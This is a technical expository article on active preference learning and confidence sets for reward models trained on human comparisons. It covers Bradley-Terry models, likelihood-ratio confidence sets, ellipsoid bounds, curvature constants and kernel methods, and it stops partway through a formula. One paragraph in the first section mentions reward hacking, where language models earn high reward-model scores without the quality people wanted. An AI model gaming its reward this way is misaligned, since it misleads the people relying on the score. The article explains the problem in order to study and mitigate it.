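# Active preference learning with confidence sets, and how far its theory applies to reward models trained on human feedback

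## Learning rewards from comparisons, and why uncertainty matters

Active preference learning is a family of methods for learning what people want by asking them to compare things, choosing the comparisons so that few are needed. Its best-known use today is in training language models. A person, or another language model in their place, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A program uses many such choices to learn a numerical score for responses, called the reward. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high reward.

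People's choices cost money to collect and never determine the reward completely. One way to handle the remaining uncertainty is to keep a confidence set, the collection of reward functions that the choices so far have not ruled out. This set can help pick the next comparison and make a system more careful while the reward is uncertain. The theorems about confidence sets depend on assumptions about how people answer. It is a separate and harder question how much of the theory still holds when the reward model is a large neural network and real people make the choices.

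### From comparisons to a reward model

In a comparison, a labeller judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the output of many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The labeller preferred GPT-4's response. Comparisons are attractive because the labeller doesn't have to write an ideal answer or grade either response on a scale. Roboticists adopted them for similar reasons. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people cannot reliably assign a number to a robot's action, and that even experts struggle to demonstrate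 good behaviour on a robot with more than a few degrees of freedom.

A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. In practice, engineers build one by replacing the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single score. Theorists mostly study a simpler version, in which the language model supplies a fixed list of features $\phi(x,y)$ (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B) and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$.

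The difference in reward between the two responses of a comparison is the reward gap. To learn anything from answers one also needs an answer model, a rule that turns a reward gap into the probability of each answer. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 adds less than five percentage points, so it is hard to tell a large gap from a very large one using people's answers. People depart from this rule in several ways, but most of the theory assumes they follow it.

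The usual way to fit the reward is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Suppose ten people answer the same comparison and seven pick the first response. With a gap of $g$, the probability of that record is proportional to $\sigma(g)^7(1-\sigma(g))^3$, which peaks where $\sigma(g)=0.7$, at $g=\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$. If all ten had picked the first response, a larger $g$ would always make the record more probable, so there would be no peak and the estimate would grow without limit. This is one reason theorems in the area tend to assume a reward bound, a limit on the size of the rewards or of the parameters.

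With many comparisons and shared features, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\theta^\top[\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)]\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y_i^-$ the other one. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Because all prompts share the same $\theta$, an answer about one prompt changes the predictions for others.

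### What the answers leave open

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every gap, and therefore every probability, unchanged. No number of comparisons could detect this shift, and its size can differ from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a response to a different prompt that scores 1. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model on held-out comparisons, calibration and downstream results, and not reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

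A related problem can arise within a single prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed list of items, maximum likelihood determines the scores up to one constant, provided the comparison graph is strongly connected. A graph is strongly connected if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. The ten-out-of-ten case above fails this test because the losing response never won. Researchers remove the remaining constant by convention. For instance, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero.

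Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards if we don't know how erratically the labeller chooses. A temperature $\tau$ can express this erraticness by dividing the reward gap, so that the probability becomes $\sigma(\text{gap}/\tau)$. A gap of 1 at temperature 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 3 at temperature 3, so a 73% split could come from a consistent labeller who sees a small difference or an erratic one who sees a large difference. If the temperature is fixed, multiplying the rewards by a number greater than 1 keeps the ranking the same but moves the probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which can be detected with enough answers.

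The scale of the rewards therefore has to be fixed by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers how much weight a user gives to each of several known reward measures. It makes the weights add up to one and estimates the temperature separately. Ordinary reward-model training sets the temperature to one, usually without comment. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists the equivalent choice, logistic noise with a scale of one, among the assumptions that produce the Bradley-Terry model. A claim such as "rewards never exceed 5" has meaning only once the scale is fixed.

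### Uncertainty that answers remove, and randomness that stays

Suppose a fitted reward model gives 50% for some comparison. Labellers may have answered many comparisons like it and split evenly, in which case more answers will not shift the prediction. Or it may be that no answer so far bears on the comparison, and then a handful of answers might move the prediction to 95%. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and call randomness aleatoric if it stays in the answers whatever one learns.

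*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their own uncertainty, includes the standard way of splitting the two. Code the answer $Y$ as 1 or 0, and let $r$ range over the reward functions that are still plausible. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid r]\big) + \mathbb{E}_r\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid r]\big),$$

with the epistemic part first. Say two reward functions are equally plausible, and one predicts 95% where the other predicts 5%. The average prediction is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which about 0.20 comes from the disagreement between the functions and about 0.05 from the randomness of the labeller. If both functions predict 50%, the total is again 0.25, but now all of it is randomness. A selection rule (the formula that picks the next comparison) that used only the average prediction would treat the two cases alike and spend money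 on the tie.

Under the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed reward function, the only irreducible randomness is in the answer to each comparison. Uncertainty about the reward is then purely epistemic, and enough well-chosen comparisons could in principle remove it, except for uncertainty about the reward's additive constant and scale. Some researchers instead assume that the reward varies randomly around a mean, in which case some uncertainty about it would remain.

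Ignoring epistemic uncertainty wastes questions and can also lead to reward hacking, where responses get high measured reward without the quality that people wanted. Training against a reward model favours responses with high predicted reward, but some of these score highly only because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data and the model overrates them. A single fitted score does not show which responses are overrated in this way.

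A confidence set replaces the single best-fitting reward function with all the functions that fit the answers nearly as well. The radius sets how much worse than the best a function may fit and still be included. The answers settle a comparison, at the stated error probability, if every function in the set ranks the same response higher, and leave it open otherwise.

An error probability of 5%, for example, means that if we repeated the whole data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting confidence sets should contain the true reward function. Coverage is the fraction that actually do. A larger radius raises coverage but rules out fewer reward functions, so a set with perfect coverage can be too large to be useful.

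Checking coverage directly requires knowing the true reward, so researchers do it in simulation. Shen and colleagues simulated labellers using the answer model and prior distribution that their method assumes. Their nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The intervals are for the reward weights divided by the temperature, which is the combination that answers can determine. This is close to the easiest test possible, since the simulated labellers followed the assumed rule exactly. The results support the calculation when its assumptions hold, but they don't establish what coverage would be with people. These intervals are calibrated in the sense that their actual coverage roughly matches the stated figure. Predicted probabilities are also called calibrated when they match observed frequencies, and a reward model can be calibrated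 in one sense but not the other.

### The loop, and its place in training

Active learning with a confidence set repeats four steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the answers so far.
2. Build the confidence set around the fit.
3. Use a selection rule to pick the next comparison, or a batch of them, and put it to a labeller.
4. Add the answers to the data and go back to the start.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built a large version of this for language models. For each prompt, a pool of 30 open-weight models generates candidate responses. The reward model gives each candidate a score with an upper and a lower bound, a selection rule picks two candidates, and a large language model labels the pair instead of a person. The reward model then trains on the enlarged dataset before the next batch. Its bounds come from the spread of predictions among several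 small networks. They are used like a confidence set, but no theorem guarantees that they contain the true reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model, and finally optimise the language model against that reward by reinforcement learning. The active learning loop belongs to the second step, though developers can also keep it running while the language model changes. Preference training is now one part of a longer process, and Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. Developers use preference data for what no program can check, much of which concerns style and qualities that are hard to quantify. Some developers skip the reward model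 but still need comparisons, because they train the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, most often with direct preference optimization.

Learning from comparisons is much older than language models. Thurstone published on paired comparisons in 1927, and Bradley and Terry in 1952. In 2009 Yue and colleagues studied dueling bandits, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses two options and learns only which of them won. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives an early account of the problem, and *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) traces its original motivation to information retrieval. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of reinforcement learning from preferences to independent 2011 papers by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng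 and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. A year later Bıyık and Sadigh used comparisons to learn how people wanted a simulated car to drive or a robot to toss a ball. They chose the comparisons in batches of ten because computing each question separately kept the person waiting. Researchers then used human preferences to train language models to summarise and follow instructions, and the release of ChatGPT made the technique famous.

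### What the comparisons are for

These fields used comparisons for different purposes, and the purpose affects which comparisons are worth asking for. Suppose a prompt has three responses whose true rewards are 4, 1 and 0.9.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Such a model must rank the response with reward 1 above the one with reward 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers the better of these two only 52.5% of the time. If labellers compared only that pair, it would take roughly 1,500 answers for a 95% interval around the observed share to be expected to exclude 50%. Shared features can reduce this number, because comparisons of other pairs then carry information about this one, but near-ties still need the most answers.

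Someone who only wants the best response needs none of those answers. The usual measure here is the suboptimality gap, the reward lost by using the learned choice instead of the best one. It is zero whenever the reward model ranks the response at 4 first, even if it swaps the other two. Zhao and Jun object to this measure because they think a reward model should capture the relative quality of all the responses. Their objection has more force for reinforcement learning, which also uses the scores of middling responses, than for picking the best of several samples, which depends only on the top of the ranking. For a system that learns from live users, regret also matters. It is the total reward lost on all the responses shown during learning.

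Producing good training data is a different goal. Melikidze and colleagues build on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than their absolute quality. On that view, the pair to label is the one with rewards of 4 and 0.9, where the labeller's answer is already 96% predictable. Once earlier answers have established that the gap is large, asking again adds little information about the reward, but the pair may still be an excellent training example. Minimising regret conflicts with this goal. In the version of the dueling bandit problem in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), regret is zero only when the best option is compared with itself, and a pair of identical responses gives a language model no contrast to learn from.

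## Building a confidence set from answers

Whatever the comparisons are for, the loop needs a rule for deciding which reward functions the answers have ruled out. The usual measure of fit is log-loss. For a reward function $f$ and $t$ answers, it is

$$L_t(f) = -\sum_{s=1}^{t}\log P_f(y_s \mid q_s),$$

where $q_s$ is the $s$-th comparison, $y_s$ is the answer to it, and $P_f$ is the probability of that answer under the Bradley-Terry model if $f$ is the true reward. An answer to which $f$ assigned 95% adds 0.05 to the total, and an answer to which it assigned 5% adds 3.0. The radius is the largest excess over the lowest total that the confidence set allows, and the hard part is proving that a small one is enough.

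### A finite list of candidates

Suppose the true reward function $f^*$ is one of $N$ candidates. Then a radius of $\log(N/\delta)$ is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the set

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \Big\{ f : L_t(f) \le \min_g L_t(g) + \log\tfrac{N}{\delta} \Big\}$$

contains $f^*$ after every answer, however long the data collection goes on. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$ the radius is $\log 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$.

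The proof is easiest to follow as a story about betting. A gambler bets on each answer at fair odds, meaning the odds implied by the true reward function. The gambler doesn't know the truth and trusts some candidate $f$ instead. Say the true probability that the first response wins is $p$, while $f$ predicts $q$. The gambler puts a share $q$ of their money on the first response and $1-q$ on the second. Fair odds multiply a winning bet on the first response by $1/p$ and one on the second by $1/(1-p)$, so the expected factor by which the gambler's money changes is

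$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = q + (1-q) = 1.$$

Starting from one unit of money, the gambler's fortune after $t$ answers is

$$M_t(f) = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{P_f(y_s\mid q_s)}{P_{f^*}(y_s\mid q_s)} = \exp\big(L_t(f^*) - L_t(f)\big),$$

which is the likelihood ratio of $f$ to the truth. Given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value equals its present value. Probabilists call such a process a martingale, and since this one starts at 1, its mean stays at 1.

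The calculation still holds if the learner uses all the earlier answers, in any way, to choose the next comparison, provided that it chooses before seeing that comparison's answer. Then $p$ and $q$ are the two numbers for the chosen comparison.

Now let $N$ gamblers, one for each candidate, start with $1/N$ each. Their combined fortune is also a martingale with mean 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the combined fortune always stays below $1/\delta$, and no single $M_t(f)$ ever reaches $N/\delta$. Taking logarithms gives $L_t(f^*) - L_t(f) < \log(N/\delta)$ for every candidate $f$ at every time $t$. When $f$ is the best-fitting candidate, this inequality is the condition for $f^*$ to be in the set.

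In *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023) trace this kind of argument to Wald in 1945 and to Robbins and colleagues in 1972. They say that researchers in interactive machine learning had made little use of it.

The number of answers needed to exclude a wrong candidate depends on how much its predicted answer probabilities differ from the true ones. If the true gap is 3 and a candidate has the gap reversed, each answer lowers that candidate's log-likelihood by 2.7 on average relative to the truth, and about four answers exclude it. If the true gap is 1 and the candidate predicts a tie, the average drop is only 0.11 per answer, and excluding it takes about 90 answers.

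### Where the proof needs the answer model

The $p$ terms cancel only if the answer model is correct. The $p$ outside each fraction is how often labellers actually choose the first response, and the $p$ inside is the model's prediction of that frequency under the true reward function. If the actual frequency is $\pi$ instead, the expected factor becomes $\pi q/p + (1-\pi)(1-q)/(1-p)$, which is above 1 for every $q$ on the same side of $p$ as $\pi$. A gambler who bets with such a $q$ can expect to gain even against the true reward function, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

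Even a small departure from the Bradley-Terry model can exclude the true function from the confidence set. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 3 and labellers follow the model, except that they choose at random on 10% of comparisons. The better response then wins 90.7% of the time instead of 95.3%. A candidate function with a gap of 2.28 fits this frequency exactly, and its log-likelihood lead over the true function grows by about 0.018 per answer on average. After roughly 550 answers to comparisons like this, the true function falls outside the set of radius 9.9. Collecting more data makes the error worse, because the set shrinks around the wrong function.

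The proof also assumes that the labeller's temperature, which is part of $P_f$, is known, that $f^*$ is on the list, and that every answer is included. If labellers can skip comparisons they find hard, or if someone discards answers after reading them, the recorded answers may no longer have the frequencies that the model predicts.

### From a list to a continuum

A reward model with real-valued weights has infinitely many candidates, so $\log(N/\delta)$ is infinite. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, get around this by spreading the initial money evenly over all parameter vectors $\theta$ in a $d$-dimensional set whose members have length at most $S$. No single vector then holds any money, but vectors close to the best fit make nearly the same predictions, and together they hold some. If we shrink the whole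 parameter set by a factor $c$ towards the best fit, the small copy holds a share $c^d$ of the money. Within it, the total log-loss differs from the best by at most $2SL_tc$, where $L_t$ is the steepest slope of the total log-loss. This gives a radius of

$$\log\frac1\delta + \min_{0<c\le1}\Big\{ d\log\frac1c + 2SL_tc \Big\}.$$

The term $d\log(1/c)$ does the job that $\log N$ did for the list. Choosing $c$ well makes the radius grow like $\log(1/\delta) + d\log(St/d)$.

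Several papers reduced the radius's dependence on $S$. In 2021, Abeille and colleagues gave a set whose radius, measured in log-loss, grows like $dS^3\log t$. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2023) reduced this to about $(d+S)\log t$. In the 2024 version, $S$ appears only inside a logarithm. The user still has to supply $S$, because the set contains only parameter vectors shorter than $S$.

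Emmenegger and colleagues avoid counting candidates by predicting each answer with a running estimate fitted only to the earlier ones. The likelihood ratio of this estimate to the true function still has an expected value of 1 for each answer, so the set can keep every function whose total log-loss exceeds the estimate's accumulated loss by at most $\log(1/\delta)$, about 3.0 at the 5% level. This threshold does not depend on $N$, $d$ or $S$. However, the running estimate predicts worse than the function that looks best in hindsight, particularly early on, and those early mistakes widen the set. They therefore give less weight to answers that the estimate was poorly equipped to predict, and they prove that this reweighting preserves coverage.

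### How large the published radii are

Theorems about regret depend mostly on how fast a radius grows, so their proofs are often careless with constants. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study general classes of reward functions with rewards between $-S$ and $S$. They use the same log-loss set with radius

$$\beta_t = \tfrac52 + 60(2S+1)\log\frac{\mathcal{N}_T\,(e+\log(1+t))}{\delta},$$

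where $\mathcal{N}_T$ is a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. For a finite list we can put $N$ in its place. The table below evaluates four radii at $\delta=0.05$ and $S=3$ after 50 answers. The linear classes have ten features, chosen only for illustration.

| Set | Class of reward functions | Radius after 50 answers | Fewest answers that could exclude anything |
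|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, $\log(N/\delta)$ | 1,000 candidates | 9.9 | 2 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | linear, $d=10$ | 56 | 15 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | linear, $d=10$ | 210 | about 80 |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | 1,000 candidates | about 4,960 | about 850 |

The last column follows from a limit on how much one answer can reveal. If rewards lie between $-3$ and 3, reward gaps lie between $-6$ and 6, and a single answer can separate two functions by at most 6 units of log-loss. Fifty answers can separate them by at most 300. A radius of 4,960 therefore excludes nothing, and the "confidence set" is still the whole list until about answer 850. (In the two papers by Lee and colleagues $S$ limits the gap itself, so one answer separates two functions by at most 3.)

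The general formula is valid and, unlike the elementary radius, covers infinite classes. Ben Yahmed and colleagues summarise it as order $\log(\mathcal{N}_T/\delta)$, which is enough for their regret theorem. But if the list is finite and only coverage is needed, the elementary radius is also valid and is 500 times smaller.

High dimension is a harder problem. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and Lee and colleagues' bound on $L_t$, even the 2024 set needs around 5,500 answers at $S=3$ before it can exclude even one reward function.

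### The ellipsoid for linear rewards

To find the largest reward gap that a log-loss set allows for some comparison, a program has to solve an optimisation problem, and it has to do this again for each comparison it considers. With linear rewards an ellipsoid around the best fit gives the answer by a formula. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use one. Write $z_s$ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $s$, so that the reward gap is $\theta^\top z_s$. The shape of the ellipsoid comes from the information matrix,

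$$H_t(\theta) = \lambda I + \sum_{s}\sigma'(\theta^\top z_s)\,z_sz_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons already answered.

Each answer adds information in the direction $z_s$, weighted by the slope $\sigma'$ of the logistic function at the reward gap. This slope equals $p(1-p)$, the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 for an even comparison, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, so predictable answers add little information. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible while some directions have no answers.

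Das and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\theta^*-\hat\theta_t)^\top H_t(\hat\theta_t)\,(\theta^*-\hat\theta_t)} \;\le\; C\,S^{3/2}\sqrt{d\log\frac{St}{d}+\log\frac{t}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_t$ is the maximum likelihood fit among vectors of length at most $S$, the feature vectors have length at most 1, and $C$ is a constant. More features (larger $d$) and a smaller error probability $\delta$ both widen the ellipsoid, and so does a larger reward bound. If we write $\rho_t$ for the right-hand side, the reward gap of any comparison $z$ lies within

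$$z^\top\hat\theta_t \;\pm\; \rho_t\sqrt{z^\top H_t(\hat\theta_t)^{-1}z}.$$

The square root is large in directions where the answers so far carry little information. Several selection rules rank comparisons by it.

The lemma doesn't give a value for $C$. This matters a great deal for judging whether an interval excludes zero, but not for ranking comparisons, because $\rho_t$ multiplies every width equally. At $S=3$, $d=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and 50 answers, $\rho_t$ is about 30 times an unknown constant. The derivation also has a small error. Das and colleagues take the underlying radius from the 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues, which assumes vectors of length at most 1, but the difference between two feature vectors of length 1 can have length 2. Replacing $S$ with $2S$ fixes this and changes only the constant.

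Lee and colleagues do track the constants in their 2024 ellipsoid. For the same numbers, and with $\lambda = 1/36$, the multiplier is 21.4. The standard large-sample approximation would use 4.3, so the proven ellipsoid is about five times as wide as the standard one. The approximation covers all directions at once, but only at one time fixed in advance.

### The curvature constant

Proofs about logistic models often depend on the smallest slope of the logistic function over all reward gaps that the assumptions allow. The curvature constant $\kappa$ is one over this slope, and it grows exponentially with the reward bound $S$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that $\kappa$ is already about 22,000 at $S=5$. Rewards then lie between $-5$ and 5, so the gap can be 10, and at that gap a labeller picks the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons. An answer to such a comparison adds about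 1/5,500 as much to the information matrix as an answer to a comparison of evenly matched responses.

The value of $\kappa$ depends on two conventions. If $S=5$ limited the gap instead of the individual rewards, $\kappa$ would be about 150. In some papers, including *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020), $\kappa$ is the smallest slope itself, so $1/\kappa$ is the large number.

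Because $\kappa$ describes the worst comparison allowed, it can be huge even if the learner never asks about such a pair. The ellipsoid of Das and colleagues doesn't contain $\kappa$ because the information matrix uses the slopes of the comparisons actually asked. But $\kappa$ does appear in their bound on the final policy's suboptimality gap, which shrinks like $\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ after $T$ answers, up to factors of $d$, $S$ and logarithms. They think this dependence is unavoidable when the loss is measured in rewards rather than win probabilities.

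### Three responses to one prompt

For example, suppose labellers compare three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with a reference response. A wins 22 of 40 comparisons, B wins 9 of 10 and C wins 30 of 40. Each alternative has its own parameter, its reward gap over the reference, and the best estimate of that gap is $\log(\text{wins}/\text{losses})$. With $n$ answers and a win share of $\hat p$, the information matrix is the single number $n\hat p(1-\hat p)$ (leaving out $\lambda$), and the usual approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus $1.96/\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)}$.

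| Response | Record | Information | Estimated gap | Approximate 95% interval | Interval valid at all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 of 40 | 9.9 | 0.20 | [−0.42, 0.82] | [−0.77, 1.20] |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 2.20 | [0.13, 4.26] | [−0.18, 7.69] |
| C | 30 of 40 | 7.5 | 1.10 | [0.38, 1.81] | [0.05, 2.37] |

B has the highest estimate and by far the widest interval. The interval is wide partly because B has only ten answers and partly because each answer carries less information when the answers are lopsided. C has a lower estimate, but its answers are stronger evidence that it beats the reference.

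The approximate intervals depend on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, which is true for large samples under certain conditions. For B, this assumption is doubtful. An exact binomial calculation for 9 wins in 10 gives about [0.22, 5.98], so the approximation puts the upper end much too low.

The 95% coverage of these intervals also holds only at a single time fixed in advance, whereas an active learner checks its intervals after every batch and acts on the results. If someone checks such an interval at ten evenly spaced points during data collection, the chance that it misses the true value at least once is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as checking continues indefinitely.

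Adaptive questioning can also bias the records themselves. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of beating the reference in each comparison, and the learner drops it if it loses the first comparison but asks once more if it wins. Its record ends at 0 wins of 1 with probability 50%, 1 of 2 with probability 25%, and 2 of 2 with probability 25%. Its average win share is then 37.5%, below its true win probability of 50%.

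The last column of the table avoids both problems. It applies the method of Emmenegger and colleagues with a simple running estimate, which predicts after $k$ wins in $n$ answers that the response wins next time with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For B, the accumulated log-loss of these predictions is 4.70. Adding $\log 20\approx3.00$ gives 7.70, and the interval contains every gap whose log-loss is at most 7.70. The best-fitting gap has a log-loss of 3.25. B's interval now includes zero, so ten answers don't settle whether B beats the reference if the learner was free to stop or switch at any point. C's interval still barely excludes zero. Each interval has its own 5% error probability, and covering all three gaps jointly would need $\delta = 0.05/3$ and wider intervals.

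### Which bounds allow adaptive data

Zhao and Jun base their method on a bound by Jun and colleagues that requires a fixed design, meaning that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on earlier answers. Jun and colleagues warn that bandit algorithms break this assumption. Zhao and Jun therefore end their main algorithm by asking every comparison from its main rounds a second time and fitting the final reward model only to the new answers. The bound applies because the list of comparisons is fixed before these answers arrive.

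In explaining this step, they remark that many similar bounds also need non-adaptive data, and they mistakenly cite a 2011 bound for linear bandits as an example. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári built the confidence ellipsoid in that paper, *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, for adaptive data. Their theorems let each action depend on all earlier actions and rewards, and hold at all times simultaneously. The paper's introduction lists three earlier papers that went wrong by overlooking the dependence between past observations and future choices.

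The 2011 bound applies to numerical rewards with added noise and a least-squares fit, so it couldn't simply replace the one that Zhao and Jun use. But the logistic confidence sets of Lee and colleagues and of Das and colleagues also allow adaptive data, so asking everything twice isn't necessary.

Doubling the labels of the main rounds may still be a good choice. Jun and colleagues note that bounds for adaptive data, which hold for all directions at once, are wider by a factor of $\sqrt d$. With ten features, the intervals are about three times as wide, and since width shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, the same precision takes roughly ten times as many answers rather than twice as many. Zhao and Jun's simpler greedy algorithm is harder to defend because it computes its intervals from the fixed-design formula but chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so the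 bound doesn't cover those intervals.

### What the user has to know in advance

Even when a bound holds for adaptive data, somebody has to supply the numbers used to compute it. Some algorithms require only $S$, while others require quantities that nobody would know before learning the reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) ask a labeller only when the uncertainty about a comparison exceeds a threshold. Their theorem sets the confidence radius using the smallest slope of the answer model, and the threshold using $\Delta$, the smallest nonzero difference in reward between a best response and any other response to the same prompt. In *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause allow nonlinear rewards by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are. Their bound on a norm of the reward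 function corresponds to $S$, and the width of their intervals includes both this bound and $\sqrt\kappa$.

| Method | What the user supplies | What appears only in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary set | list of candidates, $\delta$ | nothing |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $S$, $\delta$ | $\kappa$ |
| Das and colleagues, theoretical version | $\delta$, and $S$ for the constrained fit and the prescribed $\lambda$ | $\kappa$ and the constant $C$ |
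| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | $S$, covering number, number of rounds | $\kappa$ and a measure of how hard the class is to explore |
| Zhao and Jun, main algorithm | $\delta$, a lower bound on the smallest slope ($1/\kappa$) | smallest reward gap among the comparisons |
| Zhao and Jun, greedy algorithm | $\delta$, number of answers | smallest reward gap, in a bound for one special case |
| Ji and colleagues | $S$, smallest slope ($1/\kappa$), $\Delta$ | nothing further |
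| Pásztor and colleagues | $S$, $\kappa$, $\lambda$, $\delta$, kernel | nothing further |

Anyone who can supply $S$ can also compute a worst-case $\kappa$, so taking $\kappa$ as an input requires no further knowledge. It does make the intervals wider, however. When $\kappa$ is 22,000, the factor $\sqrt\kappa$ in an interval's width is about 150, and the algorithm uses these wide intervals to choose comparisons. If $\kappa$ appears only in the guarantee, the guarantee is weak but the intervals can still be narrow. $\Delta$, by contrast, depends on the unknown rewards that the algorithm is meant to learn, so in practice its threshold becomes a setting to tune.

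Almost every method with a guarantee also needs $S$, which the user can't confirm from the answers alone. If a response never loses, any very large gap fits the answers about equally well. If the user sets $S$ too low, the set excludes the true reward function from the start, and more data can't bring it back. Setting $S$ too high is safer, but it enlarges the radius by an amount that depends on the formula. Raising $S$ from 3 to 30 makes the radius of Ben Yahmed and colleagues almost nine times as large. For the 2024 set of Lee and colleagues, with ten features and 50 answers, the radius less than doubles.

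## Uncertainty estimates for neural reward models

Most of the confidence sets described so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but a neural reward model usually learns the features along with their weights. Theorists have extended the guarantees to some nonlinear rewards, but each extension requires assumptions that are harder to check or gives intervals that may never become narrow. The uncertainty estimates that engineers use with large reward models have no coverage guarantee.

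### A linear layer on frozen features

If a reward model keeps the language model fixed and fits only a final linear layer, the confidence ellipsoid for linear rewards applies directly. Its coverage depends on the true reward being exactly linear in the language model's features.

Suppose the language model gives identical features to a correct proof and to one with a subtle error. The feature difference $z$ is zero, so the estimated gap $\hat\theta^\top z$ and the width of its interval are also zero. The method therefore predicts with no uncertainty that labellers are indifferent between the proofs, however strongly they prefer the correct one. More answers can't fix this, because every choice of weights gives the two proofs the same reward.

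Pásztor and colleagues measured how much a learner can lose when the true reward isn't linear. In each of 2,000 rounds, the learner chose a point from a grid on a square, and a simulated labeller compared it with a fixed reference. The reward was the Ackley function, a standard test problem, flipped so that it peaks at the centre, whereas a linear function on a square is highest at a corner. The learner with linear confidence bounds lost a total of 1,810.3, measured in win probability. Rewards ran from $-3$ to 3, so choosing the worst point loses $\sigma(3)-\sigma(-3)\approx0.905$ per round, and choosing it every time loses the same total of 1,810.3. A learner with the kernel bounds described below lost 24.

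This case is extreme because it has only two coordinates. A linear layer on 4,096 features from a language model can represent far more, but the high dimension makes the confidence ellipsoids very wide.

### Kernel methods

With a kernel $k(a,b)$, the fitted reward of a response depends on its similarity to responses that labellers have already judged. Pásztor and colleagues turn any such kernel into one for comparisons:

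$$k^D\big((a,b),(c,d)\big) = k(a,c)+k(b,d)-k(a,d)-k(b,c).$$

This is large when $a$ resembles $c$ and $b$ resembles $d$, and it changes sign if one of the pairs is reversed. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all comparisons and at all times,

$$\big|\sigma(\hat h_t(a,b)) - \sigma(f^*(a)-f^*(b))\big| \le \beta_t\, s_t(a,b).$$

Here $\hat h_t$ is the estimated reward gap, so the interval is for the win probability and not for the gap itself. Writing $q$ for the comparison $(a,b)$, the width comes from

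$$s_t^2(q) = k^D(q,q) - k_t(q)^\top (K_t+\lambda\kappa I)^{-1}k_t(q),$$

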